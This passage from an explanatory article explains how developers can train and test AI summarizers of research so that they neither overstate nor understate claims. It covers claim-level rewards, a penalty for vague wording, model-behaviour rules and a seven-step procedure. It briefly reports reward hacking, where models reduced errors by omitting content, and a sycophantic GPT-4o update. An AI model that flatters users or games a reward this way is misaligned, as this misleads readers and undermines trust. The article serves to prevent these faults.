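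The closest a summary can come to declining to answer is omitting a claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* found that rewards for an image description's overall quality reduced false claims partly by making descriptions shorter and less complete. Its own reward counts errors claim by claim and lets the developer set the balance between false claims and omissions. With equal penalties for all errors, the model made 2.18 false claims and 0.49 omissions per image. With the heaviest penalties for severe errors, it made 1.32 false claims but 0.92 omissions.

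To discourage vague wording, the same system multiplies the reward by:

> exp(−c × max(0, n − n₀))

Here n is the number of vague phrases, such as "possibly" or "A or B", n₀ is the number allowed for a text of that length, and c sets the severity of the penalty. If c is 0.2 and two vague phrases are allowed, a description with five would keep 55% of its reward.

For research, the developer should count only the hedges that have no counterpart in the source, rather than set an allowance based on length, because a short abstract can contain a lot of doubt. Understating a claim by one step on the scale of claim strength should also lose as many points as overstating it by one step. A summary would then lose points for using "was associated with" for a randomized trial or "improves" for the Danish study.

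### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its model Claude should not flatter people or try to maximize engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about you is, someone you go back to because they do you good. It should also express calibrated uncertainty and avoid creating false impressions through selective but true statements, which the constitution treats as deception. This rule against deception would cover a summary that reports "higher" memory scores when they were only "slightly higher".

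OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, likewise rules out flattery and misleading people by omission. It also ranks answers in the same order as Fein and colleagues did, with giving no answer ranked below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one. That ranking is easier to turn into a test than Anthropic's principle, but it needs care with summaries. If a paper claims only that coffee "may" protect memory, then "coffee protects memory" is not a more confident right answer, because the doubt is part of the claim.

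Rules like these state what a company wants, but training may still reward something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### An order of steps for a developer

1. Measure the current model on the kind of research it will explain, counting raised and lowered claims separately. Without this baseline, no later change can be judged.
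2. Rewrite the instructions to name the specific faults, allow the model to copy hedges, and compare two temperatures. Keep a change only if the total number of distorted claims falls.
3. Add a claim-by-claim check against the source, after testing the checker on planted errors. For a product that handles few summaries, or has editors, this may be enough.
4. If training for engagement is still planned, clean the preference data first. Have raters see the source, and remove or reverse the pairs in which a bolder claim beat a faithful one. Add questions about the study's limits if the reward measures learning.
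5. Audit the reward with minimal pairs from both observational studies and randomized trials. Edit the reward model only if it penalizes caution that the raters themselves accept, and repeat the audit afterwards.
6. Try the reward out through best-of-N selection or a short training run on two reference models. Stop if hedges, completeness or accuracy fall, even if the fault that prompted the correction has gone.
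7. Train the full model, run the four-version test, and have people rescore a sample. Repeat the measurements whenever the reward, the reference model or the instructions change.
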